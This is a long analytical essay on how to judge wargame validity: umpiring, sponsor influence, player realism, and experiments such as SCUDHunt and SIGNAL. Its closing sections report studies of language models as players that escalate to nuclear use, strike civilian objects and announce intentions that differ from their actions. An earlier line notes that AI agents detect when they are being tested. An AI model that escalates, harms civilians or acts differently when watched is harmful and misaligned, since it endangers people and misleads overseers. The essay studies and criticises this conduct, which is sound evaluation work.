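He is right, because no decision in the game caused the error. Red's players did not order a deception or give up anything to carry one out, and Blue's players had no fair chance to discover the error by checking another source. An analyst who credited Red with a successful deception would be reporting something that did not happen in the game. Excusing faults afterwards also invites bias, since umpires can keep the ones that suit the sponsor and correct the rest.

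Designers who want displays to fail, as real ones do, should set rules in advance for how often this happens, how large the errors are and how an alert operator might notice them. To catch other faults, the game's staff can record every unit's true and displayed positions each turn. Any difference that doesn't result from the rules is a game artefact, even if it is small enough to look plausible. If players have already acted on it, the umpires should replay the turn or tell the analysts which later events it affected.

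### Real communication in a simulated war

The enemy in a wargame is imaginary, but when a player misreads a colleague's message, the mistake is real, which is why Rubel is willing to treat staff work in a game as experimental data. Perla, Markowitz and Weuve (2005), in *Game-Based Experimentation for Research in Command and Control and Shared Situational Awareness*, give an example from Global 2001, the successor to the Naval War College game about networked forces. Players passed on bad information so quickly that it almost led to an inadvertent act of war. In other cases, everyone agreed that someone else was responsible for solving a problem. These observations came from one unrepeated game, but they gave the navy something specific to investigate.

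Researchers developed a much simpler game, SCUDHunt, to study communication under controlled conditions. In *Gaming and Shared Situation Awareness* (2000), Perla, Markowitz and colleagues describe the first experiment, which they ran for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Four players search a grid of 25 squares for three hidden Scud missile launchers. Each player controls different sensors, such as a satellite, a drone or a spy, and is the only one to receive their results, some of which are false. At the end of each turn, every player names the squares they think are most likely to contain launchers.

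The experiment measured shared situational awareness, meaning how far the players agreed on where the launchers were. The score is the total number of squares the players name, divided by the number of different squares named. If four players name three squares each, and together they name seven different squares, the score is 12 ÷ 7, or about 1.7. With four players, the score ranges from 1, when no two players name the same square, to 4, when all four name the same set.

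Six teams each played six games, one for every combination of communication (telephone, text chat or none) and display (with or without a shared display of everyone's search results). The display did not show which sensor had produced each result. The teams played the six conditions in different orders so that practice would not favour any condition. Averaging the published team scores gives these results.

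| Communication | Without shared display | With shared display |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | 2.43 |
| Text chat | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Telephone | 2.40 | 2.59 |

Communication and the shared display each raised agreement a good deal, but having both was only slightly better than having one. Text and voice did not differ significantly, but the players had as much time as they wanted, so this might change in a real battle.

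The score measures agreement rather than knowledge. Four players who each named three squares at random would score about 1.2, while four who named all 25 would score a perfect 4 without knowing anything. The researchers made such inflated scores less likely by asking players to name as few squares as possible and by not telling them their scores. They collected data on accuracy but did not have time to analyse whether teams that agreed were also right.

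Schaab, Dressel and colleagues (2007), in *Performance in Non-Face-to-Face Collaborative Information Environments*, did examine accuracy, using 28 pairs of students in separate rooms. Half of the pairs trained twice on their own sensors, and the other half trained on their own and then their partner's. Each pair played one game by voice and one by text, and again the medium made no significant difference. In the second game, the cross-trained pairs found more launchers. Partners in the other pairs agreed with each other more, but more often on the wrong squares.

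The finding about agreement is weak. Agreement is measured for each pair, so the 56 students produced 28 results to compare, but the published statistics appear to count every pair twice. Counting each pair once reduces the test statistic from 4.49 to about 2.2, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Even so, a reviewer should not accept a high score for shared awareness as evidence that a team knows what is going on.

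The Naval War College used SCUDHunt in 2002 to compare styles of command. In some games a fifth player gave the other four direct orders, in others they followed a plan from higher command, and in the rest they coordinated freely. Teams seemed to agree more and be more accurate under direct orders. But internet connections failed, the software stalled and some players misunderstood their sensors, so Perla and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate the effect of command style from the players' confusion. Like a display error, the failed connections can't count as realistic friction, because nobody had designed them into the game.

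### Clues from the game itself

Players can pick up information from the way a game is set up, as AI agents do when they work out that they are being tested. In some games of the first SCUDHunt experiment, players shared a display but could not communicate, and the designers meant to keep them from knowing which sensor had produced which result. But one player said that by the fifth game it was fairly clear where teammates would put their sensors. Perla and colleagues noticed that teams with a regular search routine did better in these games.

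The scores fit this explanation. The team that played with only the display in its first game scored 1.42, barely above the 1.36 average for games with neither tool. The five teams that played with only the display in a later game scored between 1.97 and 3.18. One team's first game is weak evidence, and real colleagues also learn each other's habits. But a sponsor who wants to know how well strangers can work from a shared display should not rely on the display-only average of 2.43.

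SCUDHunt's rules also give players clues. In the 2002 experiment, the players knew there were exactly three launchers, whereas a real search team would have to keep looking after finding the third. Schaab and colleagues told their students that only the strike plan after the fifth turn would count, and they list "It's only the last strike that matters" as an example of the messages they classified. These clues were the same in every condition, so they probably barely affected the comparisons. They would matter much more if an army used the game to estimate how quickly its own teams could find hidden launchers.

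Even an invitation to a wargame can be a clue, because people who attend one expect a war. In Global 2000, Red prepared its attack under cover of an annual exercise. Suppose that one such exercise in 100 is cover for an attack, and that Blue sees a warning sign that is ten times as likely before an attack as before a harmless exercise. A real staff should then put the chance of an attack at about 9 per cent, but a player who arrived 90 per cent sure of an attack should put it at about 99 per cent. A game can't fairly test whether a staff would recognise a surprise attack unless the players believe that nothing may happen. The organisers therefore have to run some sessions without an attack, which takes up a lot of valuable time when the players are senior officers.

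Players may also recognise the scenario. The German staff college game drew on the battle of Königgrätz in 1866, which Prussia won after a second Prussian army reached the Austrian flank. A player who remembers this knows which flank to watch. One solution is a disguised scenario, which keeps the military problem but changes the names and the map. The handbook of Wargame Developments (2019), a group of wargame designers, includes this method. Disguising the scenario can also remove knowledge that the real commanders had, such as which roads turn to mud in the rain, so the briefing has to restore it.

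A game's map can reveal where Red will land. If the designers draw one beach in detail and leave the rest of the coast blank, Blue will defend that beach. To check for this before the game, a reviewer can ask people who won't be playing to predict where Red will land. All of them get the same intelligence reports, but half see the game's map and half see an ordinary chart. If the group with the game's map predicts better, the designers should draw the other beaches in equal detail.

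## Checking the umpire's rulings and the sponsor's influence

A game with accurate weapons and realistic information can still go wrong when an umpire rules on a disputed move. Suppose Red sends a submarine to sink the only tanker that supplies Blue's island garrison. Red's player argues that the tanker must slow down in a narrow channel, where it will be an easy target. Blue's player replies that two escorts will be waiting there. If the umpire rules that the tanker survives, the sponsor may never hear about it, but if it sinks, the garrison runs out of fuel within a week and the sponsor learns of a serious fault in the plan.

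### Five ways to rule on one move

The Prussians tried to settle such disputes with rigid rules for calculating results. Hanley (2017) says in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* that umpiring based on the game director's judgement became more popular as wargaming spread after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870. Epstein says many umpires had found the rules too slow for real operations.

The US Naval War College's handbook, which Epstein quotes, distinguishes three methods of umpiring. In rigid umpiring, results follow predetermined rules and data. In semi-rigid umpiring, the lead umpire can change the result the rules produce. In free umpiring, the umpires rely on their professional judgement. A panel of umpires can use any of these methods.

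For high-level policy games, the game designer Tom Mouat recommends estimative probability, in which all participants estimate the odds independently and reveal their answers at the same time. In groups of fewer than about twenty, the organisers use the median, so that one extreme answer has little effect, and record how far apart the answers were.

In the table below, which uses invented figures, the umpire rolls a number from 1 to 100 and gets 45. Red sinks the tanker if its chance of success is at least 45%.

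| Method | Source of Red's chance | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Table for submarine attacks on escorted ships | 40% | Tanker survives |
| Semi-rigid | The same table, plus 10 points for the narrow channel | 50% | Tanker sinks |
| Free | Judgement of one umpire, a former escort captain | 30% | Tanker survives |
| Panel | Median of three free umpires (30, 35 and 60) | 35% | Tanker survives |
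| Estimative | Median of five participants (10, 50, 60, 60 and 70) | 60% | Tanker sinks |

The submarine, the escorts and the die roll are the same in every row, so only the umpiring explains why the results differ.

A rigid ruling has the advantage that analysts can inspect the table behind it. Rubel thinks the outcome of a rigid game deserves some weight if its rules represent combat well. That condition is hard to meet, since the Cold War rulebooks disagreed widely even about simple hit rates. The table may also have no row for an unusual move, such as falsifying the tanker's navigation signals.

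With a semi-rigid ruling, analysts can remove the umpire's adjustment and see whether the result changes. Here the tanker survives if the table's 40 per cent is used, so the game's finding of a fault in the plan depends on the ten points the umpire added. The sponsor can ask submariners whether the channel justifies that increase.

Rubel trusts free umpiring less, because the sponsor's objectives, the time available and the interests of other stakeholders influence the rulings. If the sponsor wants to see how the garrison rations fuel, the umpires may decide that fuel must run short by day 3 and then look for a plausible way to sink the tanker. Rubel concludes that freely umpired games can reveal defects in a plan but cannot show "who would win".

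He is clearly right about games in which the umpires work backwards from a result. When they judge each move on its merits, the difference from rigid umpiring is smaller, because some combat tables are little more than an earlier expert's judgement written down. But analysts can test a table against trials, which they can't do with an unrecorded judgement.

Estimative probability shows what a group believes. If the participant who answered 10 had answered 40, the mean would have risen from 50 to 56 but the median would have stayed at 60. The wide spread also shows the sponsor that the participants disagree about how well escorts can protect a tanker. However, Blue's players have a motive to give low estimates that a panel of outsiders would lack, though the outsiders may share the same mistaken beliefs.

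### The umpire as the dominant player

In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) calls umpires "dominant players." Sponsors often think of them as neutral referees, and he names this belief in their impartiality as a primary cause of unreliable results. He is writing about games that explore a situation or deal with a novel problem, such as a regional nuclear conflict, for which there is little experience or data to guide rulings. The umpire in such a game decides what every player's decisions achieve, and each ruling determines what the players face next. This gives the umpire more influence than a commander who makes decisions for only one side.

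The argument applies less well to an umpire who only reads results from a table. The dominant player is then whoever wrote the table, and a reviewer should ask the same questions about that person.

Downes-Martin's other primary cause is a design that makes the players' decisions the game's main output. According to Epstein, Downes-Martin would rather keep the reasoning behind them. If the umpire was wrong to sink the tanker, Blue rationed fuel in response to a problem that might never arise. But Blue's reason for rationing, that no other ship could enter the harbour, may still be true, and the sponsor can check it on a chart.

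Downes-Martin recommends studying umpires' behaviour as closely as players'. Suppose an umpire overrules the table 20 times, and 16 of the changes help Blue. If each change were equally likely to help either side, 16 or more would help Blue only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The umpire should have to explain this pattern, though it doesn't prove bias, because the table may have been unfair to Blue.

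This check, like tracing a result backwards, depends on the umpires' written reasons. Epstein takes the term "hand wave" from *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), where it means game events that break the rules because the umpires have lost track of their assumptions. Umpires can avoid this by recording the main assumptions behind each ruling. Epstein also cites a British defence handbook that recommends rotating the umpires, comparing several methods and having someone challenge the rulings. Rotation stops one person's preferences from affecting the whole game, but a new umpire who hasn't read the log may rule differently on the same move.

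### An experiment with AI umpires

Human umpires remember their rulings, so it is hard to test whether they would rule the same way twice. Epstein's October 2026 preprint, which is not peer reviewed, tested whether AI judges would, using 378 actions from nine games about the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players followed a script, so none of them reacted to a ruling.

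For each action, the script gives the player's claimed chance of success and some arguments for and against. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die, plus a modifier, reaches a target number. Epstein kept every roll fixed and changed only how the target and modifier were set:

- **Rigid**: a formula with no AI judge. For a claimed chance of *p* per cent, the target is (100 − *p*) ÷ 5 + 1, rounded to a whole number. The modifier is the number of arguments for minus the number against, up to 3 either way, with an adjustment for the player's resources.
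- **Semi-rigid**: an AI judge starts from the formula and may adjust the result within limits, giving a reason.
- **Free**: an AI judge sets the numbers itself.
- **Panel**: four AI judges from different developers rule freely, and the median decides.

In one example, the player claims a 60 per cent chance, so the formula's target is 9. The die shows 10 and the modifier is 2, so the action succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same roll, sets a target of 12 with no modifier, and the action fails.

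Epstein then had two of the judges rule on everything again.

| AI judge | Outcomes changed on a re-run, semi-rigid | Outcomes changed on a re-run, free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Each game has 42 actions, so a re-run would change one to three outcomes per game under semi-rigid rules and about six or seven under free judgement. Swapping one judge for the other changed only about 3 percentage points more of the outcomes than the judges' own inconsistency would explain, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. Anyone who wants consistent rulings from these judges should therefore consider the method before the choice of judge.

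The panel reversed 40 of the formula's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Because these changes largely offset each other, the number of successful actions rose by only eight, from 271 under the formula to 279 under the panel. A reviewer who checked only whether the panel was too lenient would have missed nearly all of the reversals.

These reversals matter most when a conclusion depends on a few rulings. One of the exercise's published findings, that a new generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work, rested on 15 rulings across the nine games. The number of games showing this pattern changed in every re-run. Another finding rested on 190 rulings, and only one re-run changed it, in one game.

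The panel's disagreements were less informative than Mouat's method would suggest. The panel reversed the formula's result about as often when its members closely agreed as when they disagreed widely. Members could answer "not sure", but none did so in 1,511 rulings.

The experiment measures stability, not correctness, because nobody knows which actions should have succeeded. The formula is perfectly stable, but it sets a target of only 3 for a player who claims a 90 per cent chance, so it may consistently reward exaggeration. The experiment had no human umpires for comparison, and Epstein did not re-run the panel. The re-runs came six weeks after the original runs, so updates to the AI systems may explain some of the changes. Epstein, who works with the project that built the exercise, argues that the results should also apply when an AI judge grades work against a rubric, but has not tested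 this.

### Japan's rehearsal for Midway

A famous case of disputed umpiring comes from May 1942, when the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on the American-held atoll of Midway in a wargame. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of the Combined Fleet, wanted to seize the atoll and sink the American aircraft carriers when they came to defend it. His chief of staff, Matome Ugaki, was the head umpire, so the staff promoting the plan also had the final say on whether it worked in the game.

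In *Improving Operational Wargaming*, Hanson (2016) reconstructs the game from memoirs and later histories. When bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese fleet, umpire Masatake Okumiya ruled that they had scored nine hits and sunk the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which sank only the *Kaga*. A carrier then returned for the next part of the game, an advance on New Caledonia and Fiji. Hanson calls it the *Akagi* in one place and the *Kaga* in another, but only the *Kaga* had been out of play.

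Historians often cite the revived carrier as evidence of "victory disease", the overconfidence that followed Japan's early successes. Rubel, however, thinks the umpires were right to stop luck from deciding a game about capabilities. He points out that bombers in level flight had generally done badly against ships, and that a lucky die roll had given them a highly improbable success.

This is a good defence of reducing the hits, and Hanson agrees that Ugaki was entitled to rule again, but it does not explain why a sunk ship was put back in the game. Reviving it could have been reasonable for practising the next operation, as refloating the fleet was in Millennium Challenge, if the planners had still treated the loss as a warning. Hanson also reports that Ugaki frequently overturned rulings that went against Japan, and an umpire who cancels only the enemy's lucky hits makes a plan look safer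 than it is.

Another ruling did more harm. Red's carriers arrived earlier than the planners expected and attacked the Japanese carriers from the flank, badly damaging them. An umpire declared this impossible, moved Red's ships away and had the turn replayed. The plan assumed that the American fleet would stay at Pearl Harbor until the attack began and then need three days to reach Midway. The umpire had used one of the plan's assumptions to reject a move that tested that assumption. He could not have known that the Americans were decoding Japanese messages, but to judge the move he only needed to ask whether their ships could already be at sea. In the real battle, American carriers attacked at about the same time and place as Red's had, and Japan lost four carriers.

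Rubel says that someone at the game asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese ones during the raid on Midway, and that the question "seems to have been ignored". His only source is a 1955 book by Mitsuo Fuchida. According to the later histories that Hanson uses, Yamamoto asked the question himself, and an air officer replied with a slogan meaning roughly "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto then criticised Vice Admiral Nagumo, who led the carriers, for having no plan to meet an ambush, and ordered him to keep half his level bombers in reserve, armed with torpedoes.

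Yamamoto therefore addressed the question, but only with a verbal order. The plan hardly changed, and Nagumo's force did not follow the order in the battle. Rubel's main criticism still holds, because the game should at least have led to wider searches for American ships.

The evidence for this is imperfect. In a 2007 history, Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully accuse Fuchida of misrepresenting events, although Hanson notes that many of the disputed passages concern the battle, not the game. Okumiya, Fuchida's co-author, was the umpire whom Ugaki overruled, so he was well informed but not impartial. Without a full record of the rulings, nobody can count how often Ugaki helped each side.

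The same navy had used wargames well only months earlier. In a September 1941 rehearsal for Pearl Harbor, Red, led by Captain Kanji Ogawa, a former naval attaché in Washington, disrupted both waves of the attack and sank two Japanese carriers. The planners accepted the result and changed the fleet's approach to reduce the chance of detection. They still made no plan for the American carriers being absent, as they were when the attack took place. Hanson attributes the difference between the two rehearsals mainly to organisational culture, since by May 1942 a string of victories had left Yamamoto and his staff unwilling to accept criticism of the plan.

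### How sponsors bend a game

Yamamoto was in effect the sponsor of the Midway game, and his own chief of staff controlled the rulings. Other sponsors have less direct ways to get the result they want. According to Hanson's summary, *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) warns game directors about pressure from their own superiors and senior players as well as from sponsors.

Downes-Martin and colleagues, who met for the Military Operations Research Society in 2017, asked one team of experienced wargamers how they would build a game to mislead a decision maker. Their working hypothesis was that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". The hypothesis makes sense because few people will act on an obviously bad game.

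The team found opportunities for deception at every stage. A dishonest designer can write objectives so general that they hide a preferred result. The rules can omit anything that threatens that result, such as electronic warfare in a game about aiming missiles. The designer can also make advocates of a new concept the umpires, or calculate results with a simulation that nobody can inspect. Afterwards, whoever writes the report can leave out awkward events or use secrecy rules to withhold them. In the tanker example, a sponsor who wanted to protect the plan could end play on day 4, before the garrison runs out of fuel.

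The list comes from the members' experience and does not show how often any of this happens. Downes-Martin and colleagues cite three risk factors present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and nobody expected exact replication in their field. All three are common in wargaming. They add that risk factors don't prove wrongdoing, and that some people who distort a game sincerely believe they are right.

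A sponsor's satisfaction is poor evidence that a game was sound. Weuve and colleagues call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, provided a game could realistically achieve them. One example is winning support for a doctrine, which may be realistic if the audience respects games and is undecided. By this definition, a game that wins support for a bad doctrine can still be healthy, and they accept that healthy games can have "noxious side effects". A reviewer therefore has to ask whether the sponsor wanted to learn something or to persuade someone.

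Gil Cardona, a member of the 2017 group, wrote that a game should count as valid if its sponsor leaves satisfied that it met its objectives. He also warned against using games to justify existing opinions, but a deceptive game would pass his test.

Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend an independent review board with the authority to examine everything from the objectives to the umpiring and analysis. They would also keep sponsors and key stakeholders out of the Blue team and the umpires' room, and have them play Red instead. Rubel is wary of contractors because they hope for the sponsor's next contract, and thinks military colleges can do the job only if their staff can't lose their posts over an unwelcome result. He also wants the head of the sponsoring organisation to hear the results directly, before subordinates soften them. A board would be excessive for a classroom exercise, but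 it costs little compared with a fleet that a navy buys because of a misleading game.

### The umpiring record

Epstein proposes that anyone who uses an AI judge should publish how it made its rulings, how often the rulings changed on a re-run, and how many rulings each conclusion depends on. Readers of a wargame report should ask for the same information, along with the history of every important ruling. The record for the semi-rigid ruling on the tanker might look like this:

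| What to record | Entry for the tanker |
|---|---|
| Method, and limits on overruling | Semi-rigid; the umpire may change a chance by up to 15 points |
| Umpire, employer and any interest in the result | Retired submariner with no ties to the sponsor |
| Result under the rules alone | 40 per cent chance; the tanker survives |
| Umpire's chance and reason, written before the roll | 50 per cent, because the tanker must slow down in the channel |
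| Roll and final result | 45; the tanker sinks |
| Later reversals, and who ordered them | None |
| Conclusions that depend on the ruling | The garrison needs a second source of fuel |

The umpire has to write down the chance of an outcome before rolling, because someone who knows the roll is 45 can sink or save a tanker by setting the chance slightly above or below that number. The game's record should also show how often the umpires overruled the rules in each side's favour. A second umpire should rule on a sample of moves without seeing the original rulings, to show how many outcomes would have changed.

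If the sponsor can't produce such a record, readers should treat the game's outcomes as the umpires' opinions.

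## Checking that the players decide as their real counterparts would

Fair rulings do not help if the players make choices that no real commander would. Suppose a Blue player moves the amphibious ships within range of Red's missiles to land the marines a day early, and Red sinks them. The navy might conclude that such ships cannot survive near a hostile coast. But if a real admiral would have waited until aircraft had destroyed the missiles, the game shows only what happens when a commander recklessly sends the ships in sooner.

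A reviewer can compare each important player with the real decision maker on five points.

| What should match | Example of a mismatch | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The player has never studied the doctrine under test | The doctrine fails because the player misapplied it |
| Authority | The player can order a strike that an admiral would have to request | Blue acts too quickly |
| Incentives | The score counts ground gained but not ships lost | Blue spends ships too freely |
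| Time pressure | The player has an hour for a two-minute decision | Decisions are too careful |
| Perceived stakes | The player knows that nobody will die | Blue takes too many risks |

A game meant to predict a result needs all five to match. In a training game the trainees are the real decision makers, so the reviewer can concentrate on the pressure they face. In a game meant to find problems, Red's player needs the real enemy's forces and authority but can be bolder, because the sponsor wants to know whether the plan has any weakness.

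### Why players take risks they would avoid in war

Players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders, partly because nobody dies and nothing follows the last move. Rubel also blames the absence of subordinates. If a real admiral puts a landing force in needless danger, its commander will object, but in many games nobody plays that commander. In Cold War games, one of Blue's most common misfortunes was losing amphibious groups that players had left exposed.

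A badly designed score can have the same effect. Suppose Blue gets 10 points for capturing a port and loses 2 for each ship sunk. A player who expects to lose three ships gains 4 points by attacking. If the real navy would give up at most two ships for the port, Blue should lose 5 points for each ship sunk, and the same attack would bring a net loss of 5 points.

Designers can correct the scoring, hide when the game will end, and have someone play the landing force's commander, with the right to object. They can also make Blue's player explain any heavy losses to a senior officer, as a real admiral would have to. These changes can go too far, since players who fear losses too much will never attack. Designers can check the result by showing the same map and orders to experienced officers who are not playing and asking where they would put the ships. If most of the officers would keep the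 ships out of missile range and most players do not, the game still rewards too much risk.

Rubel warns that Red players may "mentally disengage" when the umpires forbid reasonable moves, and then make careless decisions. Other players object to the scenario so that they have an excuse if they lose. He would not accept the results of a game about a new doctrine if its key players did not understand the doctrine.

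### Internal and external validity

A game has internal validity if its design isolates the cause of a difference in results. It has external validity if the finding also holds outside the game. Suppose 50 teams play with a new drone and 50 without it, and the teams with the drone attack more often. If the organisers assigned the teams at random and changed nothing else, the drone probably caused the difference, so internal validity is good. If all the players were first-year students, external validity is uncertain, because generals might treat the drone differently.

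Many wargames, including Global 2000, lack internal validity because they have no comparison group. According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, most wargames are descriptive or correlational studies, which cannot establish causes.

Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, propose playing one simple game many times with a control group. They point out that internal validity does not require lifelike behaviour, because the analyst compares two conditions inside the same game. If players attack too often in both, the difference can still be informative. That is correct, but most sponsors want to apply the result to real commanders, and to do so they must assume that whatever makes players too aggressive does not also change how those players respond to the drone. Booth similarly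 expects a finding to apply only in settings that share the realities the game presents.

### The wargame designer's trilemma

Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, describe a three-way trade-off that makes it hard to have both kinds of validity. Designers want to be able to test a hypothesis (analytical utility), which favours a simple game with few choices. They also want the game to be faithful to the real setting (contextual realism), which adds detail. Finally, they want players to be engaged, since bored players may choose at random. Too much realism can destroy engagement, for example if a player acting as head of state also has to choose the rations and uniforms for thousands of troops.

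A game used to test a hypothesis needs enough players, and more options or scenarios raise the number required. Suppose a designer expects a new weapon to raise the share of teams that attack from 40 to 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the 5 per cent significance level, the designer needs about 95 teams with the weapon and 95 without it. With five experts per team, that is about 950 people. Testing individuals instead would take only about 190, but real cabinets decide as groups.

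Three games about cyberattacks make different compromises. In the International Crisis War Game, experts play a national security cabinet for three hours against a scripted adversary. Every team faces the same events, which makes comparison easy, but nothing the players do in the first round changes the second, so by Perla's definition it is hardly a wargame. A game by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano also has a scripted adversary. More than 250 people played it, including students, officials and officers. Each received one of four briefing packets, which varied whether the crisis began with a cyberattack and whether the player could reply with one. In Island Intercept, players represent the United States and China and respond to each other's moves. This is more engaging, but Reddie and colleagues warn that players may act out caricatures of the two governments.

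Inventing countries does not fully solve that problem. Reddie and colleagues found that players of SIGNAL, a nuclear game they worked on, treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the map had no such labels.

### SIGNAL

In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used SIGNAL to test whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Some strategists think such weapons deter attacks because a threat to use them is credible. Others fear that leaders will be more willing to use them than larger ones.

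Three players, Green, Purple and Orange, compete online for up to five rounds to build towns and bases, gather resources and keep their territory. In each round they place tokens to signal where they might act, choose which actions to carry out, and then collect income. They can negotiate, bluff and break alliances. Fixed rules determine the results, so the game needs no umpire.

Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, but Orange does not. In the 209 control games, their only nuclear weapon was a high-yield one that destroys six spaces on the map. In the other 216 games, Green and Purple also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one space and another that disables infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. The 1,275 player records came from volunteers, a university laboratory and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

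Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people on similar choices, and half of them had the smaller weapons in the scenario. The percentages below are calculated from their published regression results.

| Measure | High-yield weapons only | Smaller weapons added |
|---|---|---|
| Games with any nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
| Games with nuclear use before the last round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey respondents who recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
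| Survey respondents who ranked it first | 9% | 15% |

The smaller weapons made a large and statistically significant difference to nuclear use in the survey but almost none in the game. Sample size does not explain this. If the smaller weapons had multiplied the odds of nuclear use by as much in the game as in the survey, the rate of use would have risen by 18 percentage points, from 73 to 91 per cent. The game's data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 9.

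One possible reason is that survey respondents could recommend as many options as they liked without giving anything up. When Reddie and Goldblum looked only at people who ranked nuclear use first, the difference was smaller and no longer significant. In the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game* (2019), Reddie says that people answering a survey have "no skin in the game" and that a game with winners and losers is more likely to show how they would really respond.

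However, the game is not clearly the better guide. Its players used nuclear weapons in nearly three-quarters of games, while no country has used one in war since 1945. Players willing to use a large weapon that destroys six spaces have little need for a smaller one. A real leader who would never use a large weapon might still be tempted by a small one, but the game had few players like that. So although SIGNAL has good internal validity, its null result is weak evidence about real governments.

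Reddie and Goldblum also checked whether players saved their nuclear weapons for the last round, after which nobody could retaliate. The effect seems to have been small. Of the 156 games that reached the last round without nuclear use, players used nuclear weapons in 41 (26 per cent). In a five-round game, the totals in the table imply an average rate of about 22 per cent for the earlier rounds.

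### When inexperienced players are good enough

SIGNAL also allows a rough comparison between players with and without relevant experience. Players who had worked in national security were about as likely as others to use nuclear weapons. Those who reported knowledge of nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to use nuclear weapons first, but this result was only marginally significant. But players used the high-yield weapon more in games with more national security workers. Reddie and Goldblum conclude that the differences between games with more and fewer such players were negligible. A 2022 study by Joshua Kertzer likewise found little evidence of a gap between elites and the public.

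This is limited reassurance. The players reported their own expertise, and very few were over 50, so the sample is unlikely to have included many people who had advised a president. The estimate for national security workers is also imprecise, since their odds of using nuclear weapons could have been anywhere from a third lower to 50% higher than other players'. The comparison also covers only how often the groups used the weapons, whereas a sponsor of this experiment would need to know whether both groups respond the same way when smaller weapons become available.

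Lakkaraju and colleagues treat whether non-experts are suitable as something to test in each case. They report that earlier studies found cognitive biases in both experts and non-experts, though the biases may differ. They add that even players who decide quite differently from experts can reveal the range of possible strategies.

Inexperienced players are good enough for finding a weakness in a plan, provided an expert then checks that the enemy could exploit it. They are also suitable for testing whether a game's rules work. They suit games in which the real decision makers are inexperienced too, such as one about how the public would respond to an evacuation order. They are a poor choice for estimating how often generals would attack, or for testing a doctrine that takes years to learn. In other cases, a sponsor can run most of the games with students and the rest with officers. If both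 groups respond similarly to the change under study, the sponsor can give the student results more weight.

### Language models as players

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can play a thousand games in the time it takes to assemble one team of officers. A sponsor who wants the model to stand in for a human leader needs evidence that it decides as such a leader would. That evidence isn't necessary if the sponsor wants to know how the model itself behaves, perhaps because an army plans to take its advice.

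*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early studies. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with American national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and they could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Both studies used models that are now obsolete, so their results are weak evidence of how a current model would play. But anyone who claims that a model can substitute for a leader needs to compare it with human experts, as Lamparth and colleagues did.

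#### Testing the model itself

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. The models acted for the warring nations and chose targets over several turns. All three attacked civilian objects, which breaks the legal rule that attackers must distinguish them from military targets. The breach rate ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent across the models. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a test of only one or two turns would have missed the increase.

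Drinkall compared the models with one another rather than with human officers, which is enough for this purpose because the law sets a standard that does not depend on what officers usually do. The results are less certain to apply to a real headquarters, because Drinkall tested publicly available models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. An army would have to repeat the test on the version it plans to use, with the same instructions and access to information. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, also evaluates models themselves and covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

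In Payne's own experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time, from options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude used nuclear weapons, at least tactical ones meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing.

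Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight games with a fixed final turn. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which ends at 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effects. A fixed final turn also leaves players with no later turns to consider once they reach it. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect. Hiding the final turn would then show how much of that effect came from the players knowing when the game would end.

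A reader also has to separate the models' choices from the effects of the game's rules. Payne's game sometimes replaces a player's action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, and Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step (a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other), and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. Some of Payne's own footnotes wrongly describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war.

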